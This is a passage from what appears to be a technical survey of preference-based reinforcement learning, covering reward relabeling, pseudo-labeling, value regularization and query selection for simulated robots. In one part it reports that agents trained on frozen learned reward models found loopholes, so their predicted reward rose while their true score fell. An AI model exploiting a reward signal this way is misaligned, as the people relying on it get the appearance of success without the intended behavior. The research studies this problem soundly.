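Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA with their noisy scripted teacher. At its strictest setting, it answers at random unless the returns of two episodes differ by at least 30% of the agent's recent average. The share of queries that this teacher could tell apart was:

| Task | Disagreement rule | S-EPOA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% |
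| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% |

Even with S-EPOA's rule, the teacher answered more than half of the queries at random. Half of those answers are right by chance, which puts the share of correct labels on Walker at about 73%, up from about 62%. On the running Quadruped, the share rises only from about 63% to 64%, so better labels can explain little of any gain there.

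S-EPOA nevertheless learned better than the earlier methods on most of the locomotion tasks and on three robot-arm tasks. In an ablation on the Quadruped running task, skill pretraining accounted for a large part of the improvement, and it helped with either rule for choosing queries. Replacing APS with two other skill-discovery methods, DIAYN and CIC, made little difference. S-EPOA also learned faster with an ideal teacher, so its benefit doesn't come only from avoiding comparisons that are hard to judge.

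The advantage looks smaller when Mu and colleagues vary the number of labels. They compare S-EPOA with SURF, which generates additional training data from each label, under the same strict teacher. S-EPOA's average return was 444 to SURF's 404 with 500 labels, 507 to 488 with 2,000, and 569 to 468 with 10,000. The reported margins were often larger than these gaps, including ±116 for SURF with 500 labels and ±197 for S-EPOA with 10,000. SURF's results varied much more than S-EPOA's at 500 and 1,000 labels, so the clearer benefit may be that S-EPOA fails less often when labels are scarce.

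Mu and colleagues also gave S-EPOA far more pretraining than PEBBLE, between 55 and 111 times PEBBLE's 9,000 steps. Trading computing time for the teacher's time is legitimate if the experimenter counts only labels. But the results don't show that learning skills is better than seeking novel states for equally long. The ablation doesn't show this either, because it compares a million steps of skill pretraining with none.

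Mu and colleagues also answered queries themselves, 20 in each of three runs per method. Their answers matched the true reward more often on the pairs that S-EPOA chose. This is the most direct evidence that skills help a human teacher, though it comes from a few expert labelers.

### Distances that do not match the task

Both kinds of pretraining depend on a measure of distance, and the distance between raw states may have little to do with what a teacher cares about. Suppose kicking on the ground gives Walker a joint velocity 5 units from any earlier one, while getting up raises its torso by 1 unit. The kick earns log 5, or 1.61, and getting up earns log 1, or zero, although a teacher who wants Walker to walk would care far more about getting up. Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation still leaves the kick with the higher reward.

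A designer can choose a better distance measure. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the estimator to use the raw state, a learned encoding of it or only selected features. Measuring distance in torso height and forward speed alone would steer Walker toward useful behavior. But the designer would need to know which features matter for the task, and the labels are partly meant to provide that information.

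Irrelevant variation can also mask the reward for reaching new states. If the state included ten extra sensor readings, each taking a new random value between 0 and 1 at every step, even a motionless robot would be about 0.4 from its nearest neighbor in a buffer of 10,000 states. Moving 0.1 into new territory would raise that distance only to about 0.41, so the agent would have almost no incentive to move.

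Mutual information avoids this problem. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) studies empowerment, an objective that measures how much information the agent's choice of skill gives about future states. The paper divides the state into a part the agent can influence and a part it cannot, and proves that the second part contributes nothing to the objective. Random readings don't depend on the skill, so they provide no information about it. The proof doesn't rule out rewarding variation that the agent does control, such as a hundred ways of kicking on the floor. It also wouldn't carry over directly to S-EPOA, because the extra weight on novelty adds plain state entropy to the mutual information.

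Choosing a distance is harder with images. A slight camera movement can change almost every pixel while the robot's situation stays the same. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) therefore measures distances between the outputs of a fixed feature extractor. Because the extractor doesn't change, the distance between any two states stays the same throughout training, which makes the reward more stable. A fixed extractor may ignore details that matter for the task, but one that learns alongside the agent makes the reward shift. *B-Pref* left out images because learning such representations is a separate problem. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the environment records a rendered frame at every step, but the warm-up still computes its novelty reward from the simulator's states.

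### Behavior that the agent finds and then loses

The novelty reward keeps changing as the buffer fills, so a policy can discover a region and then abandon it. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* that a method may find many states during pretraining and still end with a policy that spends its time in a small region. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of this loss of coverage to the policy. The usual policy draws its actions from a single bell curve, so it cannot represent two very different good choices in the same state, even if the buffer contains both.

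The loss may not matter much for the first queries, since PEBBLE keeps the old clips in its buffer and can still show them to the teacher. It matters more afterward, because the agent collects its next clips with the narrow policy.

Pratticò and colleagues address this with an algorithm called ROVER, which trains a single policy to cover many states. In its simplest form, with a finite number of states, the policy minimizes the sum of the squared shares of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The sum is 0.25 if the policy divides its time equally among four states (4 × 0.25²), and 1 if it stays in one state. ROVER also learns a model of the environment, and sends actions the data don't cover to an imaginary "sink" state with a controlled penalty. When the researchers trained the model on only the most recent batch of data, a version without the sink oscillated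 between the first few rooms of a simulated building, while the full version expanded to more rooms and kept covering the earlier ones.

On navigation tasks, including some with image input, ROVER covered the space more evenly than standard methods and gave agents a better start on later tasks with sparse rewards. These tasks have a small set of discrete actions, unlike Walker's continuous torques, and the agents learned from a reward instead of from comparisons. It is therefore still unknown how many labels better coverage would save.

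### Skilled sequences that stay out of reach

Novelty greatly speeds up the search for a long chain of correct actions only if the state shows progress along the chain. If any wrong action in the ten-step lock sends the agent to the same dead end, each further correct step leads to a new state, which earns a high novelty reward. An agent that kept every correct move it found and guessed the next would open the lock after about 11 attempts on average, compared with 1,024 for random guessing. If the state instead records only which actions the agent has taken, all 1,024 sequences are equally novel. Even an agent that never repeats a sequence would then need about 512 attempts on average, half as many as random guessing.

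Robots with many joints are often closer to the second case, because their states can differ in so many ways. Covering a space with ten distinct values per dimension takes 10,000 points in four dimensions and 10²⁴ points in Walker's 24. The states a body can physically reach occupy only part of that space, but 10,000 steps of practice still cannot come close to covering them. Most new states will involve some new way of falling, and few will involve balance.

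*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tested METRA, which it describes as the leading skill-discovery method at the time, on a simulated humanoid. METRA failed unless the researchers gave it unlabeled data or restricted the variables in which it looked for new behavior. They conjectured that other skill-discovery methods would fail too, because METRA was the only one they knew of that had found useful behavior in bodies this complex. Their own method learns from unlabeled recordings of movement, which show the agent what human-like behavior looks like before it starts to explore.

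## Relabeling old experience and stretching each label

The rewards stored in the replay buffer during pretraining become outdated when the first labels arrive, and the stored rewards become outdated again with each later batch. Early work avoided this problem by using algorithms that keep no old experience.

Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, a family of on-policy algorithms that other researchers had already applied successfully to changing rewards. For robots, they used TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. They still had to adjust its bonus for random actions, because the policy could otherwise explore too little once the reward changed.

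Discarding experience is sample-inefficient. On Quadruped, the on-policy baseline in PEBBLE's experiments collects 8,000 steps, uses them for one round of updates and discards them. PEBBLE keeps its steps and draws 1,024 of them for every update. If it makes one update per new step, it uses each step about a thousand times on average.

This also wastes labels, because the teacher provides them on a schedule. With a budget of 1,400 labels on Quadruped, PEBBLE collects 70 every 20,000 steps and uses them up after about 400,000 steps. If the agent can barely stand by then, all 1,400 labels will have gone to clips of that poor behavior.

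### What PEBBLE recomputes

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained an off-policy agent on learned rewards before PEBBLE did. Its replay buffer stores no rewards. The current reward model computes the reward each time the agent draws a step for training, so rewards are never out of date. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits the idea to both papers.

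PEBBLE stores rewards and overwrites them. After pretraining, it repeats this loop:

1. At each labeling session, the teacher compares a new batch of segment pairs, and PEBBLE adds the answers to all earlier ones.
2. The reward models train on the whole set of labels.
3. PEBBLE runs the updated reward model on every step in the replay buffer and replaces the stored reward.
4. The agent moves with its current policy, and PEBBLE stores each new step with a reward from the current model.
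5. Soft actor-critic draws random batches from the buffer and updates the critic and the policy.

For each stored step, the critic minimizes

loss = (Q(s, a) − r − γ·V(s′))²

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return after action a in state s, r is the stored reward, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state s′. The algorithm computes V(s′) by taking the critic's estimate for an action that the current policy would choose in s′ and adding the bonus for randomness. Of the values the buffer supplies (s, a, r and s′), only r depends on the reward model, so updating r is enough to make an old step useful again.

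To relabel a buffer of a million steps, PEBBLE evaluates the reward model a million times after each labeling session. Computing rewards only on demand, as Ibarz and colleagues do, would take about 20 million evaluations between two sessions at one update per step, because the agent draws the same steps repeatedly. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relabels the whole buffer, for an agent that learns to manage traffic from a language model's preferences.

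### Four stored steps

Suppose the buffer holds four steps. Two start with Walker in a crouch; in one it stands up, and in the other it kicks and ends up on the ground. In the third it stays standing, and in the fourth it keeps kicking on the ground. The first labels compared fallen robots, and the reward model came to favor leg movement. A second batch of labels then corrects the model.

| Stored step | Old reward | Relabeled reward |
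|---|---|---|
| Crouching, rises | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Crouching, kicks and falls | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Standing, stays up | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Lying, keeps kicking | 0.3 | −0.4 |

Ignore the bonus for randomness and let Walker stay in whatever position it reaches. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward is worth 100 times its size. Under the old rewards, standing is worth 20 and lying 30, so the critic learns these values for the two actions in the crouch:

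rise: 0.1 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.9
kick: 0.6 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.3

The policy therefore learns to kick. Under the relabeled rewards, standing is worth 70 and lying −40. Rising is now worth 69.8 and kicking −39.8, so when trained on the same four steps, Walker learns to get up.

Without relabeling, new experience would correct the critic slowly. If the buffer holds nine copies of the kick with a reward of 0.6 and the agent adds a tenth with −0.2, the squared loss pulls the critic toward the average reward, 0.52. An agent that prefers kicking also rarely tries to rise, so it collects few steps with the new reward for rising.

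Relabeling corrects the stored rewards at once, but the critic takes longer to adjust. Its first new target for the kick is −0.2 + 0.99 × 30, or 29.5, because it still values lying at 30. If every estimate moved all the way to its target in each round of updates, rising would overtake kicking in the tenth round. Soft actor-critic changes more gradually because it computes V from a delayed copy of the critic, which PEBBLE moves only 0.5% of the way toward the current critic at every second update. Relabeled steps can also come from states that the policy no longer visits, which is why QPA, a later method, mixes recent experience into its batches.

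### Evidence that relabeling helps

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE's components on Quadruped's walking task with 1,400 labels from an ideal scripted teacher and ten runs per variant. Relabeling significantly improved performance over a version with neither relabeling nor pretraining. Adding state-entropy pretraining as well made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final return. They attribute the gain from relabeling to the agent's robustness to changes in the reward model, and the gain from pretraining to more varied clips, which can lead to a better-shaped reward.

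The results are learning curves for a single task, so they show how the variants rank more clearly than how large each effect is. Lee and colleagues call the combination of relabeling and pretraining crucial, but they describe the effect of pretraining only on top of relabeling. It remains open how much pretraining would help an agent that trains on stale rewards.

A narrower test on Walker also suggests that relabeling helps. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts the agent with low-quality experience, all labeled with zero reward. The agent performed worse when the researchers left those rewards at zero instead of relabeling them. The teacher gave scores instead of comparisons, but the buffer works the same way.

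Relabeling makes the stored rewards consistent with one another, but they still change after each labeling session. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measured how much the predicted reward of each stored step varied from one update to the next on Walker and Quadruped. The paper's method, REED, also trains the reward model to predict how the environment changes from step to step. Where REED and PEBBLE performed about equally well, their rewards varied by similar amounts. REED helped most when labels were few, and the researchers attribute part of that gain to steadier rewards.

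### Labels from the reward model

Relabeling gets more out of each step, and a method can also get more out of each label. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added two such techniques to PEBBLE. In the first, called pseudo-labeling, the reward model answers some queries itself. SURF draws pairs of segments from the buffer that no teacher has seen, and predicts the winner with the Bradley-Terry formula. It keeps the prediction as a label only if

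the larger of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) is above τ

SURF sets the threshold τ to 0.999 on Cheetah and two robot-arm tasks, and to 0.99 on the others. These thresholds correspond to gaps of 6.9 and 4.6 between the two segments' summed learned rewards. If the reward model gives two segments totals of 6 and 1, it predicts that the first is preferred with probability 0.993, so SURF uses the pair at the lower threshold and drops it at the higher one. With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88 and SURF drops the pair at both thresholds.

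Unlabeled pairs take only computing time to produce, so SURF can discard many of them. With 100 labels in total, it draws 1,000 unlabeled pairs for every 10 that the teacher answers. Each training batch contains four unlabeled pairs per labeled one, and a pseudo-label that passes the threshold has the same weight in the loss as a teacher's answer.

A pseudo-label by itself teaches the reward model little, because its gradient on the summed rewards is proportional to the prediction error. That error is below 0.01 for any pair that passes the confidence threshold, compared with 0.73 for the wrongly predicted Walker pair earlier. SURF gets more out of a pseudo-label by changing the segments after the reward model has predicted the winner. If the model then gives that winner a probability of only 0.9, the error is 0.1, and training moves the prediction for the changed pair toward the prediction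 for the original.

SURF's other technique is temporal cropping, which it also applies to the pairs the teacher labeled. It picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a piece of that length from each 60-step segment in a pair, choosing each starting point separately at random. The two pieces must be the same length because the formula compares sums. SURF keeps the original label, assuming that a teacher who prefers one clip would still prefer it after a slight shift or cut.

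Cropping can turn one answer into 1,441 different pairs, but these are much less useful than 1,441 separate answers because any two crops of the same segment share at least 30 steps. The original label can also be wrong for a crop. If the teacher rejected a clip because Walker fell in its last five steps, a crop that ends before the fall shows a good stride but is still labeled "worse".

### SURF with 100 to 400 labels

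On Window Open, in which a simulated robot arm has to open a window, SURF with 400 labels matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with the same number fell far behind. Park and colleagues add that PEBBLE needs 2,500 labels to do as well, about six times as many. This probably overstates the saving, because 2,500 is the smallest budget listed for this task in the PEBBLE paper, and PEBBLE might have managed with fewer. Segments on this task were also 10 steps long in the PEBBLE paper and about 50 in SURF's experiments.

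With the same number of labels, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks, and on four of them it matched the agent trained on the true reward. It also beat PEBBLE on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with budgets of 100 or 1,000 labels. On Walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labeling and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and using both worked best. Across budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, SURF's advantage was largest at 50 and 100. When the agent saw camera images instead of joint positions, SURF came close to the performance of the true-reward agent on Walker with only 200 labels. All these experiments used an ideal scripted teacher and five runs per method.

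The results held up over a range of settings, with two exceptions. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance, presumably because it lets in more wrong labels. Using seven unlabeled pairs per labeled one also hurt slightly, and Park and colleagues expect that the reward model then overfits to the unlabeled data.

Ibarz and colleagues had tried semi-supervised training of the reward model on Atari games and found no significant improvement. Their result may differ from SURF's partly because they used up to 6,800 labels per game, while SURF's advantage was largest when labels were very scarce.

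### Guessing most of the rewards

With 100 labels, each comparing two 50-step segments, the teacher judges at most 10,000 steps. If the buffer grows to a million steps, the reward model has to predict the rewards of at least 99% of them without the teacher having judged them. Relabeling applies the model's mistakes to the whole buffer, along with what it has learned.

SURF's threshold removes uncertain guesses but lets confident mistakes through. *LEASE* (2024), a method for fixed sets of recorded data, accepts a pseudo-label only if the prediction is confident and the reward models in the ensemble also agree. This rule still cannot catch an error that all the models share, which is a real possibility when they have learned from the same 100 answers.

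The usual loss makes overconfidence worse. As with the near-equal clips above, training keeps widening the predicted gap between the two segments of a pair, because the loss on a correctly ranked pair, log(1 + e^(−gap)), never reaches zero. The model's confidence on the labeled pairs therefore grows even when it learns nothing new about the task.

More answers can correct the mistakes while the teacher is still answering. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. The new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score fell. This kind of persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen reward models. A small label budget creates a similar problem. SURF's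 100 labels on Walker, at 10 per session, run out after about 200,000 steps, and no answers are left to correct any loophole the agent finds after that.

### How value estimates inflate

The critic adds errors of its own. Its targets use the action that the current policy would choose, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. Suppose ten actions in some state are all worth 50, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 45 or 55. At least one estimate is then almost certainly 55, and the policy shifts toward that action. The target for the preceding state then uses the 55, and the error spreads to earlier states.

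When an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning overrates an action, it eventually tries the action, receives the true reward and lowers its estimate. A learned reward may also be too high for that action, in which case trying it reinforces the mistake. Small reward errors also add up over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the reward model overstates the reward by 0.05 at every step from some state onward, the value of that state is too high by 0.05 / (1 − 0.99), or 5.

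Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, address both sources of error, starting from PEBBLE. Their margin regularization softens each label. With a margin parameter ε of 0.05, the label (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05), and the loss is lowest at a gap of

log((1 − ε) / ε) = log 19 ≈ 2.94

Widening the gap from 2.94 to 5 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.05 to 0.007 but raises the softened loss from 0.20 to 0.26. The correction for human error used by Christiano and colleagues does not penalize wide gaps this way, because a wider gap still lowers the loss on a right answer. They used other safeguards against overfitting, including a penalty on large network weights, which they tuned to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

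Margin regularization and SURF's pseudo-labeling push the gap in opposite directions. SURF accepts a prediction only when the gap is at least 4.6 and then trains the model to be even more confident, while STAR's loss pulls the gap on every labeled pair back toward 2.94.

STAR's other component, policy regularization, limits the critic's influence on the policy. STAR trains a second, conservative critic whose targets use only actions in the buffer. If the buffer contains three actions for a state, worth 10, 11 and 12, and the ordinary critic estimates that an untried action is worth 30, the conservative target uses at most 12. STAR turns the conservative estimates into a reference policy and penalizes the real policy for moving away from it.

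Bai and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of states and actions, such estimates never exceed the optimal values. The theorem takes the reward as given, so it covers errors from untried actions but not errors in the learned reward.

### What STAR measured

The ablation removes one or both components. Each task uses an ideal scripted teacher. The scores are true return on Cheetah and success rate on the two robot-arm tasks.

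| Task | Labels | STAR | Without margin | Without policy regularization | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open | 100 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

Policy regularization and the margin both helped on every task, and removing policy regularization hurt more. Even an ε of 0.01 produced a noticeable gain. Larger values worked best on tasks with few labels, such as Cheetah, and smaller values on tasks with many, such as Sweep Into, which fits the idea that overfitting is worst when labels are scarce.

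To measure inflation directly, Bai and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states on Cheetah and compared them with the true discounted return of the current policy. The estimates were 32% too high for SURF, 25% for MRN, which also trains the reward model to improve the critic, and 7% for STAR. These percentages are inexact because the critic learns from the learned reward, and preference comparisons fix neither the baseline nor, with a noise-free teacher, the scale of that reward. STAR's lower figure could come partly from its margin, which keeps the learned rewards smaller. The higher true returns in the ablation are better evidence that the regularization helps.

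The same experiments cast doubt on SURF's advantage over PEBBLE. Bai and colleagues divided each method's score by that of soft actor-critic with the true reward, and averaged the results over three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks:

| Method | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 |

SURF scored below PEBBLE in both groups, although Park and colleagues had found it clearly better on several of the same tasks. Bai and colleagues used different settings, including labeling sessions every 5,000 steps instead of every 20,000 on Walker and Cheetah, and were testing SURF as a competitor to their own method. Both studies had only five runs per task, and SURF's advantage appears to depend on the setup. STAR's score of 1.000 on the robot-arm tasks also calls for caution, because its success rate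 on Window Open in the ablation was only 65%. The two results are consistent only if the agent with the true reward also failed often, or if they come from different points in training.

### Caution that goes too far

Regularization can also affect what the agent learns about behavior it has not tried. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed handwritten reward and corrects it with comparisons between the agent and a reference policy. In one small environment, the reference policy visited only three of the states that contained tomatoes. Early on, the teacher usually preferred the reference policy's behavior, so the standard loss raised the rewards of its steps without limit. The agent then overvalued those steps and did not explore others that might have been better. The paper's regularized loss mainly lowers the rewards that caused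 a wrong ranking, so untried behavior stays attractive.

STAR limits overvaluation in nearly the opposite way, by keeping the policy close to actions already in the buffer. This could discourage exploration, but STAR's tests on locomotion and robot-arm tasks were unlikely to reveal the problem, because every agent had unsupervised pretraining and a teacher that followed a dense reward.

*OPRIDE* (2026), a method for fixed datasets, lowers the discount factor for the steps in each batch whose value estimates vary most, so the agent is more shortsighted where its estimates are least reliable. If the factor fell from 0.99 to 0.95, for example, a reward 100 steps ahead would keep 0.6% of its weight instead of 37%. Distant errors would then hardly count, and real rewards that far away would hardly count either.

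Measurements on physical robots show that lowering the estimated value of past actions can overshoot. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes PACT, a method in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and the poor actions that came before are given lower value estimates. The paper compares the critic's estimates for those actions with the returns that followed. On all five tasks, an existing method, HIL-SERL, overestimated the returns by between 0.019 and 0.114, while PACT underestimated them by between 0.042 and 0.152. PACT's error was larger on four of the tasks. However, the returns came from successful episodes in which a person had stepped in. The robot would probably have earned less on its own, so PACT's lower estimates are not necessarily too low.

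## Choosing which pairs to show the teacher

Relabeling, pseudo-labels and regularization get more out of the teacher's existing answers, but a method can also choose which pairs to ask about. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 different segments of 50 steps, so the 20 episodes between two labeling sessions on Walker contain 19,020 segments and about 181 million pairs. With a budget of 100 labels, the teacher may see only ten of these pairs.

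### What an answer is worth to the agent

Ideally, the agent would ask the question whose answer improves its behavior the most. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues call this improvement the expected value of information. For a pair with two possible answers it is

value of asking = P(A)·J(π_A) + P(B)·J(π_B) − J(π)

P(A) is the probability that the teacher answers "A". π_A is the policy the agent would have after adding that answer to its labels, refitting the reward model, and training on the new reward. J is the return the agent expects from a policy, given what it knows at that point.

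Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. Under one, hopping earns 800 and walking 400, and under the other the numbers are reversed. Without asking the teacher, the agent expects 600 from either gait. If the teacher reliably compares a hop with a stride, the agent can pick the better gait and earn 800, so the question is worth 200. Now suppose the agent is equally unsure which of two ways of falling the teacher dislikes more. A reliable answer again provides one bit of information about the reward, but the agent plans to stay upright either way, so the question is worth nothing.

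Computing this value is intractable because it requires averaging over all the trajectories that the updated policy could produce. To compare 1,000 candidate pairs with two possible answers each, the agent would have to fit 2,000 reward models and train 2,000 policies before asking its first question. Practical rules therefore leave out the policy and select pairs whose answers are likely to change the reward model, in the hope that a better reward model leads to better behavior.

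### Uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage

The simplest rule, uniform sampling, picks pairs of segments at random from stored experience. The other rules draw a large random batch of candidate pairs and then choose from it.

Disagreement sampling asks every reward model in the ensemble for the probability that the teacher prefers A, and keeps the pairs with the highest variance:

disagreement = average over the models of (Pᵢ − P̄)²

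Here Pᵢ is the prediction of model i and P̄ is the average prediction. Christiano and colleagues chose queries this way in 2017. Entropy sampling needs only one model, with prediction P, and keeps the pairs with the highest answer entropy H(P), defined as before. H(P) is largest at P = 0.5, where the model gives both answers equal probability. PEBBLE uses entropy sampling in its experiments unless stated otherwise.

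Coverage sampling ignores the reward model and looks for pairs that differ from one another. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues join the states of both segments into one long vector, which for Walker has 2 × 50 × 24, or 2,400, numbers. They then choose a set of pairs, the centers, that keeps this quantity small:

the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest center

Finding the best set is hard, so Lee and colleagues use a greedy procedure. The usual one repeatedly adds the candidate that is farthest from its nearest center. With candidates at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and a first center at 0, it would add 10 and then 2. Swapping the two segments in a pair changes its long vector, although the question stays the same. Lee and colleagues expect this to matter little, because a random batch rarely contains the same pair in both orders.

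Hybrid sampling combines an uncertainty rule with a coverage rule. For example, it might draw 1,000 random candidate pairs, keep the 100 with the highest disagreement or entropy, and choose ten of those by coverage. This should prevent a session from using all its labels on near-copies of one uncertain pair.

Rules that rely on a reward model cannot help choose the first batch, because until the model is trained on labels, its predictions reflect only its random weights. PEBBLE picks its first queries uniformly at random.

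### Entropy and disagreement on the same three pairs

Suppose an ensemble of three reward models has already trained on some labels, and entropy sampling uses the first model.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the teacher prefers A | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots lying still | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| A low shuffle and a high hop | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.06 |
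| A stride and a fall | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0 |

Entropy sampling picks the two clips of robots lying still. All three models give each clip an even chance of being preferred because the clips are about equally bad, and a person would also struggle to choose between them. Disagreement sampling picks the shuffle and the hop, which the models have not learned to rank from the labels so far.

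Averaging the three predictions before computing the entropy would not solve the problem, because the average is 0.5 for both of the first two pairs, so both would score 1 bit. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' predictions from that score leaves 0 bits for the first pair and 0.19 for the second. This is the information formula from earlier, with three models in place of all the rewards that are still possible, and disagreement is an easily computed substitute for it.

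The disagreement rule also tends to select near-equal pairs, as Mu and colleagues showed. It avoids such a pair only if the models already agree that the clips are nearly equal. Three models can also agree and be wrong, and the rule then skips the pair that would have corrected them.

### Results on Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah

Lee and colleagues compared all of these rules in *B-Pref* by running PEBBLE on Quadruped's walking task, with ten runs per rule. They averaged the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of a few lucky or failed runs. Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

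They also counted ties, using a budget of 2,000 labels and a scripted teacher that calls a tie whenever two clips are close. Its threshold rises with the agent's skill:

threshold = (segment length / episode length) × agent's average return × 0.1

For an agent that averages 400 points, this is 0.05 × 400 × 0.1, or 2 points over a 50-step clip. The table above suggests why the uncertainty-based rules trained better agents even though they drew the most ties. If the teacher calls the shuffle and the hop a tie, every model's target is 0.5, so training lowers the first model's 0.8 and raises the third model's 0.2. A tie between the robots lying still would not change the models' predictions.

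That explanation fits disagreement sampling better than entropy sampling, which also did well. Entropy sampling may have succeeded partly because of the teacher. Reporting a tie on a near-equal pair does no harm, and an ideal teacher ranks even the closest pair correctly, but a person who guesses gives the reward model a wrong label half the time. In the experiments of Mu and colleagues, disagreement sampling used most of its queries on pairs that their strict teacher could not tell apart. The advantage of uncertainty sampling in *B-Pref* may therefore shrink with human teachers.

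In the PEBBLE experiments, which used an ideal teacher and ten runs, Lee and colleagues also found a gain over uniform sampling on Quadruped. They found no extra gain from either uncertainty-based rule on Walker and Cheetah, which they describe as relatively simple, and they note that Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar on Atari games. Quadruped has 58 state values and 12 torques, while Walker has 24 and 6. In the smaller environments, a random pair may already give the reward model useful information, which leaves less for a selection rule to add.

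### How many questions to ask at each session

A method also needs a schedule for collecting labels. With a uniform schedule, the teacher labels the same number of pairs in every session. With a decay schedule, the number starts high and falls over time, roughly proportional to T / (t + T), where t is the current step and T is a constant. With an increase schedule, the number grows over time, proportional to (T + t) / T.

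Early labels can keep the agent from pursuing arbitrary behavior, while later ones concern clips that come closer to the goal. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared a constant labeling schedule with a decay schedule, which doubled the size of the first batch, and an increase schedule, which halved it. All three used the same total number of labels, an ideal teacher and ten runs. Neither alternative brought a big gain over the constant schedule in most environments. They suggest that a schedule that adapts to the agent's progress might do better.

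This is consistent with the poor results Christiano and colleagues got when they collected every label at the start. Moving a moderate share of the labels earlier or later matters little as long as the teacher keeps labeling pairs while the agent improves.

### Questions about behavior the agent has abandoned

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the modest gains from uncertainty sampling. They observe that the pairs that seem most informative for the reward model often come from behavior the current policy no longer produces. The teacher's answers improve the reward model for that old behavior but have little effect on what the agent learns next. The paper calls this query-policy misalignment.

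Suppose the Walker agent spent its first episodes rolling on the ground in many different ways and now shuffles along upright. The reward models may still disagree strongly about which of two kinds of rolling is better, so disagreement sampling shows that pair to the teacher. The answer provides information about the reward but doesn't change the agent's plans. A comparison between a longer and a shorter step would be more useful for improving its walking.

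Older segments outnumber recent ones. In the settings of Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE chooses its queries from a buffer of 100 episodes. A segment drawn at random has a 10% chance of coming from the last ten episodes, and the chance that both segments of a pair do is only 1%.

To measure the mismatch, the researchers computed how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in the clips that PEBBLE showed to the teacher. This likelihood was low on two Walker tasks and on Cheetah. They then changed the selection rule to draw from recent episodes and kept the rest of PEBBLE the same. Both the likelihood and the return rose substantially, which is the clearest evidence that the age of the clips matters.

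*OPRIDE* similarly criticizes disagreement sampling on fixed datasets as inefficient for finding the best policy. Although a fixed dataset has no recent behavior from the agent, a label can still improve the reward model without improving the policy.

### Eight questions on a plane

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small navigation task. A point starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving up to 1 unit in each direction per step. The straight route takes nine steps. The hidden true reward is the negative distance to the goal. The scripted teacher answers only eight queries in the run, one per session, and each query compares two five-step segments.

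One experiment compared three versions of PEBBLE, which chose segments by uniform sampling, by disagreement sampling, or by drawing only recent ones. All three chose the first query at random. In later queries, uniform and disagreement sampling mostly picked segments outside the area the current policy visited. The version that drew only recent segments learned much faster.

The learned reward was inaccurate, but it penalized detours more sharply than the true reward and so gave the agent clearer guidance toward the goal. Eight labels are too few to learn the reward over the whole plane, and this model had mostly learned it for the part the agent was crossing.

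### Why errors elsewhere may not matter

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the steps that the current policy takes. Let α be the critic's average error over the same steps, measured against the return under the learned reward. The critic's error against the true return is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the first term is 2. The formula does not include reward errors in states the policy never visits, so labels there cannot tighten the bound.

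The derivation of the bound repeats the same step for every future moment, which requires the policy's next state to follow the same distribution as its current state, as in a steady gait. The bound also concerns only how well the critic evaluates the current policy. To find a better policy, the agent has to compare its usual actions with ones it seldom takes, and the reward model may be wrong about those. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an aid to intuition and do not claim that it is tight.

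### QPA

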